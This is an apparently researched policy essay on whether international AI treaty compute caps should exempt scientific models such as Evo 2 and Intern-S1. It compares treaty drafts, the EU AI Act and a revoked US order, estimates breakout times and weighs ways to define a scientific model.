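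A survey of more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes offers some evidence on whether the money worked. Deborah Yarsike Ball of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the sociologist Theodore Gerber conducted it, and the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* summarises a lecture Ball gave on the results in 2004. About 21% of the scientists said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The share was 12% among those who had received a Western grant and 25% among those who had not. Recipients of Western grants were also less willing to go than scientists who had received only Russian grants.

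This is a large difference, but the grants may not have caused all of it. Scientists who sought and won Western money may already have been better connected or more comfortable with Western partners. Comparing grant recipients with the 12% of respondents who had applied and failed would help to separate these effects, but the 25% figure combines that group with people who never applied. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. Half of the respondents had received Western grants, so rates of 12% and 25% should average 18.5%, not 21%.

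The sample has a more serious gap because the Ministry of Atomic Energy refused the researchers access to its institutes, which left out many of the nuclear weapons scientists whom governments worried about most. The ISTC programme also paid for the survey, but *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) still treats the fifth who would consider such work as a risk that policymakers must address.

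Scientists' answers about a hypothetical job can't show how many left. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that about 300 scientists who had worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated, and that nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern. Igor Domaradskij, a former laboratory director, wrote in his memoir that he had offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in 1992 because he was desperate for work.

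Many frontier AI researchers are rich and could find well-paid programming work under almost any treaty, so they would have less financial reason to go abroad. Some might still leave to keep building frontier models. They could also help a foreign project without emigrating, by sending code or advice over the internet.

The largest difference is that the ISTC aimed to stop expertise from spreading to other countries, while an AI treaty would also have to address prohibited work that scientists did at home alongside exempt projects. ISTC officials told a National Academies committee that they had never intended to keep every scientist out of weapons work at home, and that the grants didn't always pay people full-time. The committee found no evidence that the centre's money had supported military research, but a scientist could spend part of the week on an ISTC project and the rest on Russian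 weapons.

Scher and colleagues cite the ISTC as a precedent for rewarding researchers who avoid banned work. They also cite Project Overcast, in which the United States hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as evidence that a state can control experts by paying them well. But Wernher von Braun and his colleagues were soon building missiles for the United States. Keeping them together and well paid made it easier for the American government to reuse their skills.

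### What a ready team would do to breakout time

Suppose that a government already has the chips, software and data it needs. Its breakout time is then roughly the time to rebuild a team plus the time to train the model:

breakout time ≈ team delay + training FLOP ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

The table uses 40% utilisation and shows results for delays of zero, six and 12 months. These delays are assumptions, because nobody has yet rebuilt a frontier team after a long halt.

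| Training run | Chips | No team delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (3.3 × 10^24 FLOP) | 2,048 H100s | 1.5 months | 7.5 months | 13.5 months |
| Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP) | 10,000 H100s | 48 months | 54 months | 60 months |
| Grok 4 | 100,000 H100s | 5 months | 11 months | 17 months |
| Grok 4 | 1 million H100s | 0.5 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |

A ready team matters most when chips are plentiful or the target is modest. A 12-month delay for lack of a team would make up almost all of the breakout time with a million chips, but only a fifth with 10,000. With so few chips, the government would be slow even if it had kept its engineers. An exemption's effect on staff therefore matters more under a treaty like the MIRI draft, which leaves existing chips in place under monitoring, than under one that dismantles most of them.

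Practice on scientific models wouldn't eliminate every delay. A genome team could probably attempt a run like DeepSeek V3's quickly, but to repeat Grok 4 it would first have to learn the skills that scientific projects don't require. Its delay might be a few months, between the first two columns.

xAI's early history suggests that even six months may be too long for people whose skills are fresh. The company announced itself in July 2023, with founders from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories, and released its first model, Grok-1, that November. Grok-1 was far smaller than Grok 4, however, and its developers had come straight from similar work.

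After a long treaty, recovery would be slower. If 10% of a group of 150 retired or lost touch with the field each year and nobody replaced them, 89 would remain after five years and only 18 after 20, the length of the halt in *A Narrow Path*. Over that period, exempt projects would matter more for training new experts than for preserving today's. A young engineer who had never worked on a frontier model could still learn to run a large training job on proteins or DNA.

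The simple sum can also overstate the value of a ready team. If the chips had lost their fast connections and needed six months of work, a government could rebuild its team during that time without adding to the delay. Other states might not notice on the day the government made its decision. It might first gather its engineers under the cover of an exempt project, so the warning time could be much shorter than the breakout time.

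### If AI models do more of the work

Human practice may matter less than it used to. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, so a government breaking the agreement would probably have such help from the first day. Engineers who had spent ten years away could ask an AI model to explain old software, repair it and write whatever was missing. If that cut a 12-month delay to three months, a scattered team could repeat Grok 4's run on 100,000 chips in about eight months, and a team kept in practice would be only three months faster.

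Anthropic's figure is self-reported, and it covers code but not responsibility for decisions. Someone still has to choose the model's size, decide whether a strange change in the training error is dangerous, and risk months of computing on the answer. Luan was describing people he would trust with such decisions, so AI models may replace many of the 5,000 before they replace the last 150. The scarce people would then be the ones a handful of exempt projects could employ.

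Better models could eventually take over those decisions too. Helping a frontier team keep its skills would then add little to the breakout risk, and governments would have to worry mainly about the chips and the AI models already in use. Drafters can't assume this has happened yet, but a treaty signed in 2026 wouldn't necessarily lose most of its value just because some engineers had kept their skills.

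### A breakout risk, or people kept in view?

The German and Soviet cases suggest different conclusions partly because they concern different dangers. If the likely violator is a government that already has large clusters, exempt projects could give it experienced staff at short notice, as Luft Hansa did for the Luftwaffe. If the danger is that unemployed experts will help a secret project elsewhere, jobs on exempt projects could reduce that danger, as ISTC grants seem to have done. A treaty led by the United States and China would face both dangers, since each would suspect the other and both would worry about third countries.

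How much weight each deserves depends on what the engineers would do without the exemption. Under a strict research ban, they would keep their knowledge, and many would take ordinary software jobs in the same country, where a determined government could still find them. The exemption adds to the breakout risk mainly by keeping them in practice and in working teams. In the table, that effect ranges from nothing to 12 months for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

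Keeping people in known projects also helps other governments monitor them. Scher and colleagues would have treaty officials track the employment of people who used to do restricted research, which is easier when a few hundred of them work for a dozen laboratories that publish their results. If half the engineers on those projects resigned in the same month, other governments would have good reason to ask where they had gone. They would have no such warning if the engineers' own government kept them in their posts and secretly had them train a different model.

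## What do treaty drafts and existing laws already exempt?

The MIRI draft would leave most scientific AI research unrestricted, but a scientific training run above 10^24 FLOP would need an exemption that either the United States or China could veto. The other proposals either set caps too high to affect today's scientific models or make no allowance for science in the cap itself. The European Union's AI Act excludes models made only for scientific research. By contrast, a 2023 US order, since revoked, set a much lower reporting threshold for biological models than for any others.

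### Free to research, but not to train

Scher and colleagues' draft covers science in two articles. Article VIII restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. It permits and encourages research on specific applications, including drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as the work "does not advance general cognitive capabilities".

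Article IV, which contains the training cap, has narrower exemptions. Its fourth paragraph lets the agreement's technical body authorise exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body's Director-General considers safe. An exemption can allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Drug discovery might count as medical technology, but materials science and climate modelling are named only in Article VIII. A climate team planning a very large run would have to persuade the Director-General that its work was safe, and the article gives no criteria for that judgement. It also sets no upper limit on an exempt run, so the technical body could in principle authorise a protein model as large as Grok 4.

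The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, which appoints the Director-General and whose members can each veto the technical body's decisions. Either country could therefore block the other's genome project. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors from both countries must also be at the training site and approve the run in writing before it starts. The fourth paragraph doesn't lift this requirement, and its presumption of approval applies only to the technical body, so on a literal reading the inspectors could still refuse.

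If a team exceeded the limits without authorisation, the coalition would assume under Article II that it was trying to build superintelligence, even if its model only predicted DNA. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, and they would like to refine it to clearly exclude obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers. They don't say whether protein models count as obviously safe.

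Permitted research might still be monitored. Article IX suggests that American and Chinese officials could interview researchers working in fields close to restricted research. The two countries could also place auditors inside organisations that used to do AI research, or whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted ones. Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold and GraphCast, fits the first description, so it might have foreign auditors on site even while working on proteins and weather.

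### A new model the size of Evo 2

After the agreement takes effect, training a new genome model with as many parameters and as much data as Evo 2 would use 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the cap. Using 8-bit arithmetic wouldn't lower the total, because the draft counts the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

The laboratory could shrink the run to fit under the cap. If it kept Evo 2's 40.3 billion parameters, it could train on about 4.1 trillion letters of DNA, or 44% of the original data. If it cut parameters and data by the same proportion, it could train a model with about 27 billion parameters on 6.2 trillion letters. Both runs would still need ordinary approval, but not an exemption.

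To train the full-sized model, the laboratory would have to apply for an exemption and go through the approval process. It would submit all its training code and data, along with an estimate of the FLOP. During the run, it could make only small changes to the training procedure, which the technical body would have to approve in advance. The body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and could halt the run if it saw worrying capabilities.

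A team that used public genomes could easily share its data, but sharing would be harder for Basecamp Research because its own genetic samples are a large part of what it has to sell. The draft requires supervised access and a log of who has seen the data, and it bars inspectors from removing any. A company might still hesitate to show its collection to officials from two governments.

Under the fifth paragraph of Article IV, even exempt runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on the technical body's whitelist. MIRI has explained that these runs could use algorithms from before the agreement but not later ones. The convolutional layers in Evo 2 date from 2025, so they could qualify if the technical body included methods from genomics. A new kind of layer for reading DNA, developed after the agreement, would not qualify, even if it came from research that Article VIII encourages.

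Scientists could still test the new layer in runs below 10^22 FLOP. Runs that small may not show whether it works at scale, since the trials of Evo 2's layers were larger. To run a trial as large as Evo 2's, a team would first have to get the new layer onto the whitelist. The technical body can add methods, but either the United States or China could veto the change.

The whitelist is better suited to blocking new methods than to keeping teams from practising old ones. The engineering methods that Evo 2 shares with language models all predate the agreement, so a team training an exempt genome model could continue practising them even if inspectors enforced the whitelist perfectly.

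### Further training of Evo 2

A laboratory that wanted to improve Evo 2 itself would face a tighter limit. The draft treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, which it caps at 10^23 FLOP a run. The largest Evo 2 model takes about 2.4 × 10^11 FLOP to train on each letter of DNA:

10^23 FLOP ÷ (2.4 × 10^11 FLOP a letter) ≈ 410 billion letters

That is about 4% of the data used in its original training, or roughly 130 human genomes. The laboratory could train on the first 41 billion letters without asking permission, because doing so would take less than 10^22 FLOP.

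This allowance would be enough to adapt the model to a particular group of species, but not for every improvement a geneticist might want. Lengthening the sequences Evo 2 could process took 600 billion letters of training and about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so another extension of that size would exceed the limit. The smaller Evo 2 model needs less computing per letter, so a laboratory could train it on another 2.6 trillion letters within the limit, more than its original training used.

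Oddly, a laboratory with ordinary approval could use 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train a new genome model, but could not use 2 × 10^23 FLOP to improve the one it already had. Scher and colleagues wrote the lower limit with other models in mind. They estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so a treaty can't stop people from using them, but it might stop large modifications. The limit applies regardless of what a model does, so it also covers Evo 2.

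The proposal by Scher and colleagues, published in conference proceedings in July 2026, is one of the most recent and most detailed. It is unclear whether an exemption could raise its separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. Its paragraph on exemptions mentions runs above 10^24 FLOP and runs between 10^22 and 10^24, but not the post-training limit. The power to authorise "specific carveouts" is probably broad enough to cover that limit, and the technical body can also change the limits. However, a government that opposed a project could point out that the text never mentions exemptions for post-training.

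### What the other proposals allow

Another early plan, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would exempt a single international body from a moratorium on developing advanced AI. The body's member states would enforce the moratorium on everyone else, but narrow AI would remain legal. The table compares this plan with the proposals above.

| Proposal | Treatment of science | Could a laboratory train a new model of Evo 2's size? |
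|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Free research, possible exemption from the cap | Only with an exemption |
| Miotti | No exemption | No |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Narrow AI allowed | Probably, if it counted as narrow |
| Aguirre | Lighter liability for narrow systems | Yes, the cap is 444 times higher |
| *A Narrow Path* | No exemption needed at present | Yes, the cap is 444 times higher |
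| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No separate threshold for science | Yes, under their example of 10^25 FLOP |

Miotti's treaty is the harshest on existing scientific models. It would ban developing, possessing or using any AI system above 10^24 FLOP, so biologists who had downloaded Evo 2 would have to delete it. The treaty defines human-level AI as AI that isn't confined to one domain, but that definition belongs to a separate ban and doesn't relax the cap for narrow systems. Countries could write additional rules for particular fields, but the treaty gives them no power to exempt a field from the cap.

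The treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, so it is unclear how Evo 2's training would be counted. Developers now do most training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, which would hardly count on a literal reading. If officials counted two 16-bit operations as one 32-bit operation, Evo 2's total would fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting four 8-bit operations as one would lower it further, perhaps below the cap. A scientific model might then fall below the cap because of its number format, and so might a language model of the same size.

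Aguirre gives narrow systems special treatment in his liability proposal, but not in his cap. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he proposes strict liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, which means a developer must pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. Developers of small, weak, narrow or passive systems would be liable only for harm caused by their own fault if they made a case that their system was safe. Evo 2 is both narrow and passive, so its developers would have a good claim to the lighter rules, though they would still have to make the safety case.

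Aguirre's hard limits apply to every system. They include a total of 10^27 FLOP and a speed of 10^20 operations a second when a model is producing outputs. Running on all 100,000 H100s in the cluster described earlier, Evo 2 would reach only about 4 × 10^19 operations a second. That is within the speed limit but well above 10^18, the speed at which Aguirre would require developers to report.

Al Ramiah and colleagues don't distinguish scientific from general-purpose models when they discuss thresholds. They propose building limits into the chips, which could make an exemption harder to apply, because counting a chip's operations doesn't show whether they belong to a model of proteins or of English. Officials would have to give the cluster a special licence, which the licensing system described by Al Ramiah and colleagues allows, and then check what the cluster's owner trained.

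Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts regularly revise the threshold as algorithms improve. If the experts lowered it at the rate of progress cited earlier, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would fall below Evo 2's total in about 16 months, and a cap of 10^27 in five and a half years. Drafters who expect a treaty to last for decades would need to decide how to treat scientific models even if they start with Aguirre's figure.

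### Would any exemption undermine a cap?

A commenter in an online forum objected to exempting an institution like MAGIC from a cap. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is certainly safe, the commenter argued, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If it is high enough that exceeding it might be dangerous, an international institution shouldn't exceed it either, because an AI system that escapes control is just as dangerous whoever built it. The commenter thought people could accept a rule with no exceptions, even for curing cancer, but wouldn't accept one that reserved a dangerous technology for a group they didn't control.

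Miotti's treaty, which doesn't mention MAGIC, calls on countries to negotiate the creation of an agency that would research very powerful AI. The agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. The treaty doesn't explain how the agency would get that evidence without training a model above the cap, so the objection may apply there too.

The objection is weaker against an exemption for science because it treats the amount of computing used in training as a measure of a model's danger. That is reasonable for general-purpose models trained in similar ways, but a genome model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP can't plan or write software, so it doesn't pose the same risk of escaping control as a language model trained with as much computing. Scher and colleagues also set their cap below the level they expect to be dangerous, partly to leave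 room for better algorithms, so a few exempt runs would not necessarily bring the world close to that level.

The political part of the objection still holds. Once the technical body had approved one medical project, other governments would ask it to approve their own, and the United States or China would find it awkward to veto cancer research. Inspectors would also have to judge a model's purpose, which is harder than counting the FLOP used to train it.

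### The European Union looks at purpose and output

The EU AI Act mainly regulates AI systems and models that companies put on the market, and it doesn't cap training. Article 2 excludes systems and models made and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A genome model that only researchers use should qualify, whatever its size.

A language model could qualify too, because the exclusion depends on the developer's purpose, not on what the model learned. A company could train a model as large as Grok 4, use it only for research and stay outside the Act until it offered the model to customers. The exclusion makes sense in a law meant to protect customers and the public from products, but the same wording in a treaty on training could permit the frontier runs that the treaty was meant to prevent.

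Scientific models can also fall outside the Act's rules for general-purpose AI. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission chose these outputs mainly because it thinks no other type of output gives a model as wide a range of abilities as language, which a model can use to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

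One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to predict weather patterns or physical systems. It falls outside the definition because it doesn't produce the listed outputs and can perform only a narrow set of tasks. A model that transcribes speech is also outside if it can do little else, even though it generates text. Conversely, the Commission would count a model that failed the test but turned out to be unusually general.

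The guidelines' examples don't include a biology model, but by the Commission's reasoning, Evo 2 should fall outside the definition. Training it took more than 22 times the threshold amount of compute, and it generates strings of letters, but those letters represent DNA, which people can't use to hold a conversation or explain an argument. The chemistry model ether0 is a harder case because it reasons in words. Its developers would probably have to show that it could no longer do much besides chemistry.

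The Commission also revised its proposed threshold for the test after deciding that several of the smaller models it had used as examples were unrepresentative, because academic groups and nonprofits had trained them purely for research. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

Misclassifying a model under this test would usually have minor consequences. The developer of a general-purpose model must document it, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, and tougher duties normally start at 10^25 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, a similar mistake could prohibit a useful genome model or permit a dangerous general-purpose one.

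### The United States singled out biology

The US executive order of October 2023 was stricter with biological models than with any others. Under its interim thresholds, as quoted by Epoch AI, companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 if the models used "primarily biological sequence data". They had to describe their cybersecurity and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, but they didn't need permission to train. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

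The low threshold covered the largest protein and genome models. ESM3, released in 2024, exceeded it about 11 times over. xTrimoPGLM exceeded it six times over, although the order did not apply to its Chinese developers. Evo 2 would have been well above it, but the Arc Institute released the model in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. Weather and materials models were subject to the same higher threshold as language models, and none known today would have come close to it.

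The difference reflects the danger the White House had in mind. A model that designs proteins or genomes might help someone make a biological weapon even if it could never act on its own. Treaty drafters worry mainly about superintelligence, so they are more willing to exempt a narrow model. A genome project could reasonably get an exemption from a training cap and still have to report under a biosecurity law.

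The word "primarily" left a gap for models trained on a mix of biological and other data. Epoch AI points to Galactica, a language model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP on data that included protein and gene databases. Biological sequences made up only a minority of its data, so the lower threshold probably didn't apply. A much larger model could also have fallen outside that threshold. Epoch AI calculates that a run of 10^25 FLOP would typically use about ten trillion tokens, enough to include all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences. If those proteins average about 320 amino acids, they come to 2.2 trillion tokens, less than a quarter of the total.

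A developer could even have escaped the lower threshold by making a biological model's training run larger. If a company had trained Evo 2 on its existing DNA data plus a slightly larger amount of text, the run would have taken about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The data would no longer have been primarily biological, so the company would not have had to report anything until it reached 10^26 FLOP. A training cap that exempted biological models would create the opposite incentive, and a developer might add DNA to a language model's training data until the model qualified as biological.

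## What separates a scientific model from a general-purpose one?

Most models can be classified by what data the developer trained them on and whether training began from the weights of a language model. By those measures, GraphCast, AlphaFold and Evo 2 are scientific and ChatGPT is not. Language models that developers have trained further on science are harder to classify. The newest of them repairs software about as well as some of 2026's leading general-purpose models, although its developers call it scientific. Even with a good definition, exempt work could still help developers improve general-purpose models, because a better method for training a genome model may also be a better method for training a language model.

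The usual labels don't do much to separate scientific models from general-purpose ones. Epoch AI's database of biology models puts ESM3 and Evo 2 in the same "general-purpose" category as frontier language models. Biologists use the term for a model that handles many biological tasks, while a treaty drafter is worried about a model that can write code, make plans and use tools.

### Language models trained on science

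Cell2Sentence-Scale, which Google and Yale University released in 2025, is a language model trained for biology. Its developers took measurements of gene activity in more than 50 million cells from public collections and wrote each cell as a list of gene names, from most to least active. They then trained Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, on these lists and on ordinary biological text. The resulting model can answer questions in English about cells. It also predicted that a particular drug might make tumours more visible to the immune system, and a laboratory test on human cells supported the prediction.

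Microsoft's NatureLM (2025) does something similar with molecules, proteins, DNA, RNA and materials. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a model built on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B that reasons about scientific images.

The largest examples come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Intern-S1* (2025) introduced the laboratory's first, and *Intern-S1-Pro* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) expanded that model to a trillion parameters. *Intern-S2-Preview* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the model for long research tasks that followed in August 2026.

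The table estimates the compute of the further training from active parameters and tokens, as for Evo 2. It leaves out reinforcement learning.

| Model | Starting model | Parameters | Further training data | Further training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell2Sentence-Scale, largest | Gemma 2 | 27 billion | Over a billion tokens of cell data and biological text | about 2 × 10^20 |
| NatureLM, largest | Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion, about 13 billion active | 143 billion tokens, mostly molecules and sequences | about 10^22 |
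| S1-VL | Qwen3-VL-32B | 32 billion | Scientific reasoning and images | — |
| Intern-S1 | Qwen3-235B | 241 billion, 28 billion active | 5 trillion tokens, over half of them scientific | about 8 × 10^23 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | Intern-S1 | 1 trillion, 22 billion active | 6 trillion tokens of text and images | about 8 × 10^23 |
| Intern-S2-Preview | Probably Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | Scientific documents and images, then reasoning, coding and agent tasks | — |

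The smaller adaptations hardly need an exemption. Google trained Gemma 2 on 13 trillion tokens, using about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so one pass through Cell2Sentence-Scale's billion tokens of biology would add less than a ten-thousandth to the total. Even 50 passes would stay under 10^22 FLOP, where the MIRI draft requires no permission. But Intern-S1 and Intern-S1-Pro, counted as further training of an existing model, would each use about eight times the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP. So the science-trained language models whose developers are most likely to ask for an exemption are also the most general ones.

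Intern-S2-Preview is an example of what such an exemption might allow. Its developers used reinforcement learning on tasks from public collections that contain about 215,000 exercises in coding and in using a terminal, a window for typing commands to a computer. They also had the model practise inside agent programs such as Claude Code. Genome and weather projects don't provide this kind of training in long chains of actions.

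The starting model in the table is inferred from the matching parameter count and the laboratory's description of its training as continual. If that inference is right, the "scientific" training raised the score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of long software-engineering tasks, from 44% to 62%. In the same comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 59% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69%. The laboratory ran the comparison itself, but scores this close to those of general-purpose rivals leave little doubt that the model is general-purpose too.

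The scientific gains are also real. On a test of generating crystal structures, Intern-S2-Preview scored 68, while none of the seven general-purpose models compared with it scored above 17. On a set of questions about DNA, RNA and proteins, it scored 57, and the best of the others scored 14. A laboratory could therefore ask in good faith for an exemption to get results like these, and it would also get a better coding agent.

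Scientific assistants built on frontier models are easier to deal with. Google's AI Co-Scientist runs several copies of Gemini, which propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Google doesn't publish Gemini's size or training data, but the assistant itself needs little or no training, so a training exemption is mostly irrelevant. The MIRI draft would let scientists keep using an assistant like this with an existing model. The difficulty would come if a company said its assistant needed a new, larger Gemini, because training that model would be a frontier training run regardless of its purpose.

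### Five ways to draw the line

A drafter could define a scientific model by its stated purpose, as one that its developer trains solely for research in a natural science, much as EU law does. GraphCast would rightly qualify, but Intern-S2-Preview could wrongly qualify too, because its developers present it as a model for scientific discovery. A stricter reading wouldn't help much. *Intern-S1* describes its model as a step towards artificial general intelligence and calls scientific research one of the ultimate goals of that effort. A laboratory that thinks this way sees building a general-purpose model as part of doing science, so it can declare a scientific purpose in good faith.

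Developers would find it harder to argue their way past a test based on *training data*. The rule could require that at least 95% of the tokens be measurements, sequences, structures or simulation results from a natural science. Evo 2, trained on DNA alone, would pass. NatureLM started as Mixtral, which had already been trained on English text, and its later training data was mostly molecules and sequences. It might wrongly pass if officials looked only at that later data, so the rule has to count the starting model's data as well. Intern-S1's further training would qualify if the threshold were one half and papers counted as scientific data. But Intern-S1 was built on Qwen3, which Alibaba trained on about 36 trillion tokens, and including those lowers the scientific share to roughly 6%.

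Scientific papers are a problem for any rule based on training data, since a model trained only on journal articles still learns to read and argue. Developers can also turn other scientific data into text. *Intern-S1-Pro* describes using templates to rewrite tables from PubChem, a public database of chemicals, as grammatical sentences. The sentences contain the same chemistry as the tables but also teach a model to write, so a drafter should probably count them as text.

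The *form of output* criterion would limit scientific models to those trained to produce only sequences, structures, physical quantities or labels from a fixed list, and never free text, computer code or commands to other software. UMA, which returns energies and forces, would clearly qualify. The criterion would wrongly exclude Google's ProtNLM, which can do almost nothing except write short English names for proteins that nobody has characterised. That error would do little harm, because such a small model doesn't need an exemption.

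Mistakes in the other direction, where a general-purpose model passes, are more serious. Intern-S2-Preview has a separate branch that returns forecasts as numbers. If a company offered customers only that branch, the system would pass even though it contains a 397-billion-parameter language model. The words "trained to produce" also matter. Evo 2 reads each letter of DNA as one byte, the unit computers also use to store English letters, so it could conceivably print English text. A rule based on what a network could print would needlessly exclude it.

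The simplest rule is that every weight must start as a random number or come from another model that already counts as scientific. S1-VL would rightly fail because it started from Qwen. The rule would interfere little with ordinary biology. Epoch AI's database includes 253 models adapted from earlier ones, and 58 of them start from ESM-2, a protein model from Meta that is by far the most common starting point. The next most common, ProtBERT, AlphaFold 2 and ProtGPT2, are also protein models. But the rule would not exclude language models trained from scratch. Meta's Galactica (2022), which learned mostly from scientific papers, would pass because it began with random weights.

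*Measured general ability* is the criterion closest to what drafters fear. A scientific model would have to score no better than guessing on agreed tests of language, mathematics, programming and planning, even after a fixed amount of extra training on those tasks. Intern-S1-Pro would fail by a wide margin. It scored 86.6 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam across many subjects, slightly above the 85.9 its developers report for GPT-5.2.

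The test includes extra training because it might otherwise pass models like Cell2Sentence-Scale by mistake. Training on a narrow subject can damage a language model's other skills without permanently removing them. To avoid such damage, Intern-S2-Preview's developers tried leaving the main model unchanged and attaching a separate "memory", a network of four billion parameters trained on biology. At each step, a small router sets how much weight the memory's prediction gets. Adding the memory raised the average biology score from 56.9 to 60.3. Officials would have to test such a system as a whole, since the memory might look harmless on its own.

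Drafters cap training FLOP because a model's abilities can't be measured before it is trained. A test can confirm that a finished model is narrow, but regulators can't use it to decide who may start training.

The questions about data, output and starting weights can all be answered before training begins. A workable definition would require three things: no weights from a language model, at least 95% non-text scientific data, and no training to produce free text, code or commands. It needs all three because different models fail different conditions. Galactica meets the condition on weights but not the one on data, while the forecasting branch meets the condition on output but not the one on weights. Evo 2, EDEN and ESM3, the three known scientific models above the MIRI cap, should meet all three conditions, and every model in the table above fails at least one.

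### A method can cross the line when a model can't

Evo 2's design began in language modelling. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) proposed replacing attention layers with long convolutions, and reported matching the quality of a GPT-style model on a large collection of English text with 20% fewer FLOP. The test models were small and trained on at most 15 billion tokens. Evo's developers then applied the idea to DNA, and Evo 2's design, StripedHyena 2, descends from it. If the improvements made for DNA also work on text, developers could use them in language models.

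Ku and colleagues seem to expect that StripedHyena 2's advantages might carry over to ordinary text, since they present it as a design for language models in general. Its speed advantage over a Transformer (1.2 to 2.9 times) should largely carry over, because a chip does the same arithmetic whatever the letters stand for. Its prediction quality is less certain to carry over, because they tested it on DNA, which has four letters and no grammar in the ordinary sense. They recommend testing the arrangement of layers again for each new field. They also acknowledge that earlier mixed designs struggled to displace the Transformer, partly because those designs were worse at recalling details from long inputs.

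An improvement of this kind can weaken a treaty by allowing a better model under the same cap, because the method needs fewer FLOP for the same result. With a 20% reduction, 10^24 FLOP achieves what previously took 1.25 × 10^24. That is a modest change, but the gains from separate methods multiply. Scher and colleagues estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so methods that together made training five times as efficient would bring a similar model down to the 10^24 cap.

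A method that only makes the chips run faster doesn't affect the cap, but it shortens breakout time. If the full speed-up that Ku and colleagues report applied, repeating Grok 4's run on 100,000 H100s would take about two to four months instead of five. Their range reflects both faster chips and, at long sequence lengths, less arithmetic, and nobody has shown that it holds for a frontier language model.

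Publication practices and staff movements would do little to slow the transfer to language models. Ku and colleagues have released their training software for anyone to use. NVIDIA lists a founding scientist of Liquid AI and a co-founder of Cartesia AI, two companies that build language or speech models, among the contributors to Evo 2. Liquid AI's LFM2 language models, released in 2025, combine short convolutions with a few attention layers. This shows that language-model developers have a use for the idea, though it may not have come from genomics, since Evo 2 and LFM2 draw on the same earlier research.

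If a scientific model is already a language model, the method needs no adaptation. Intern-S1-Pro sends each token to eight experts. Normally a model picks the eight best experts regardless of which chips they are on, so some chips get too much work while others sit idle. The developers instead divided the experts into eight groups, one per chip, and made the model pick the best expert in each group, which gives every chip the same amount of work. They report that with this and other changes, training efficiency fell by only about 20%, although the model is four times as large as Intern-S1.

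The next model came with a faster method of reinforcement learning. Most of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating the model's attempts one token at a time. The team had a small, fast model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check those guesses together. They kept retraining the small model so that its guesses stayed accurate. *Intern-S2-Preview* reports that this made the whole reinforcement learning process 1.7 times as fast. Any laboratory training a general-purpose agent would want the same speedup.

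Other scientific methods are much less useful outside their field. GraphCast passes information around a mesh laid over the globe, and many materials models have built-in rules that make the predicted forces rotate with the molecule. These designs rely on physical geometry that text doesn't have. The training techniques from these projects do transfer, such as ways of dividing the work among chips, lower-precision arithmetic and optimisers (the procedures that turn errors into adjustments of the weights).

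### Should a whitelist admit new scientific methods?

A technique whitelist is meant to stop better methods from eroding the cap, but it makes the drafter choose between science and safety. If a treaty had frozen the list at the end of 2022, the Evo 2 team would have had to use attention layers throughout and give up the accuracy and speed gains of their new design. Medicine might have lost little in the first year, but the loss would be much larger over 20 years because each improvement builds on the last.

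If the list had included the new design, genome researchers would have had their better model, and everyone else would have had the published method. The technical body could approve the design for DNA only. That restriction would bind laboratories that train language models lawfully in monitored facilities, but a government preparing to break the treaty would ignore it and have a tested method ready to use. Anyone could also try the method on text in runs below 10^22 FLOP, unless the separate ban on research stopped them.

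That ban doesn't resolve the problem, because it depends on the same judgement. A new layer for reading long DNA sequences doesn't seem to bring superintelligence closer when a geneticist designs it, but it might a year later, when somebody tries it on English.

The least bad compromise is probably to sort methods by what they depend on. The technical body could readily admit a method that relies on the physics or geometry of its subject, as the mesh and the rotation rules do. It would be much slower to admit new sequence layers, optimisers and training systems, because these would work in any field. Weather and materials researchers could accept this. Genome and protein researchers would be held back most, because their data look most like text, and they are also the ones whose training runs already exceed the strictest cap.

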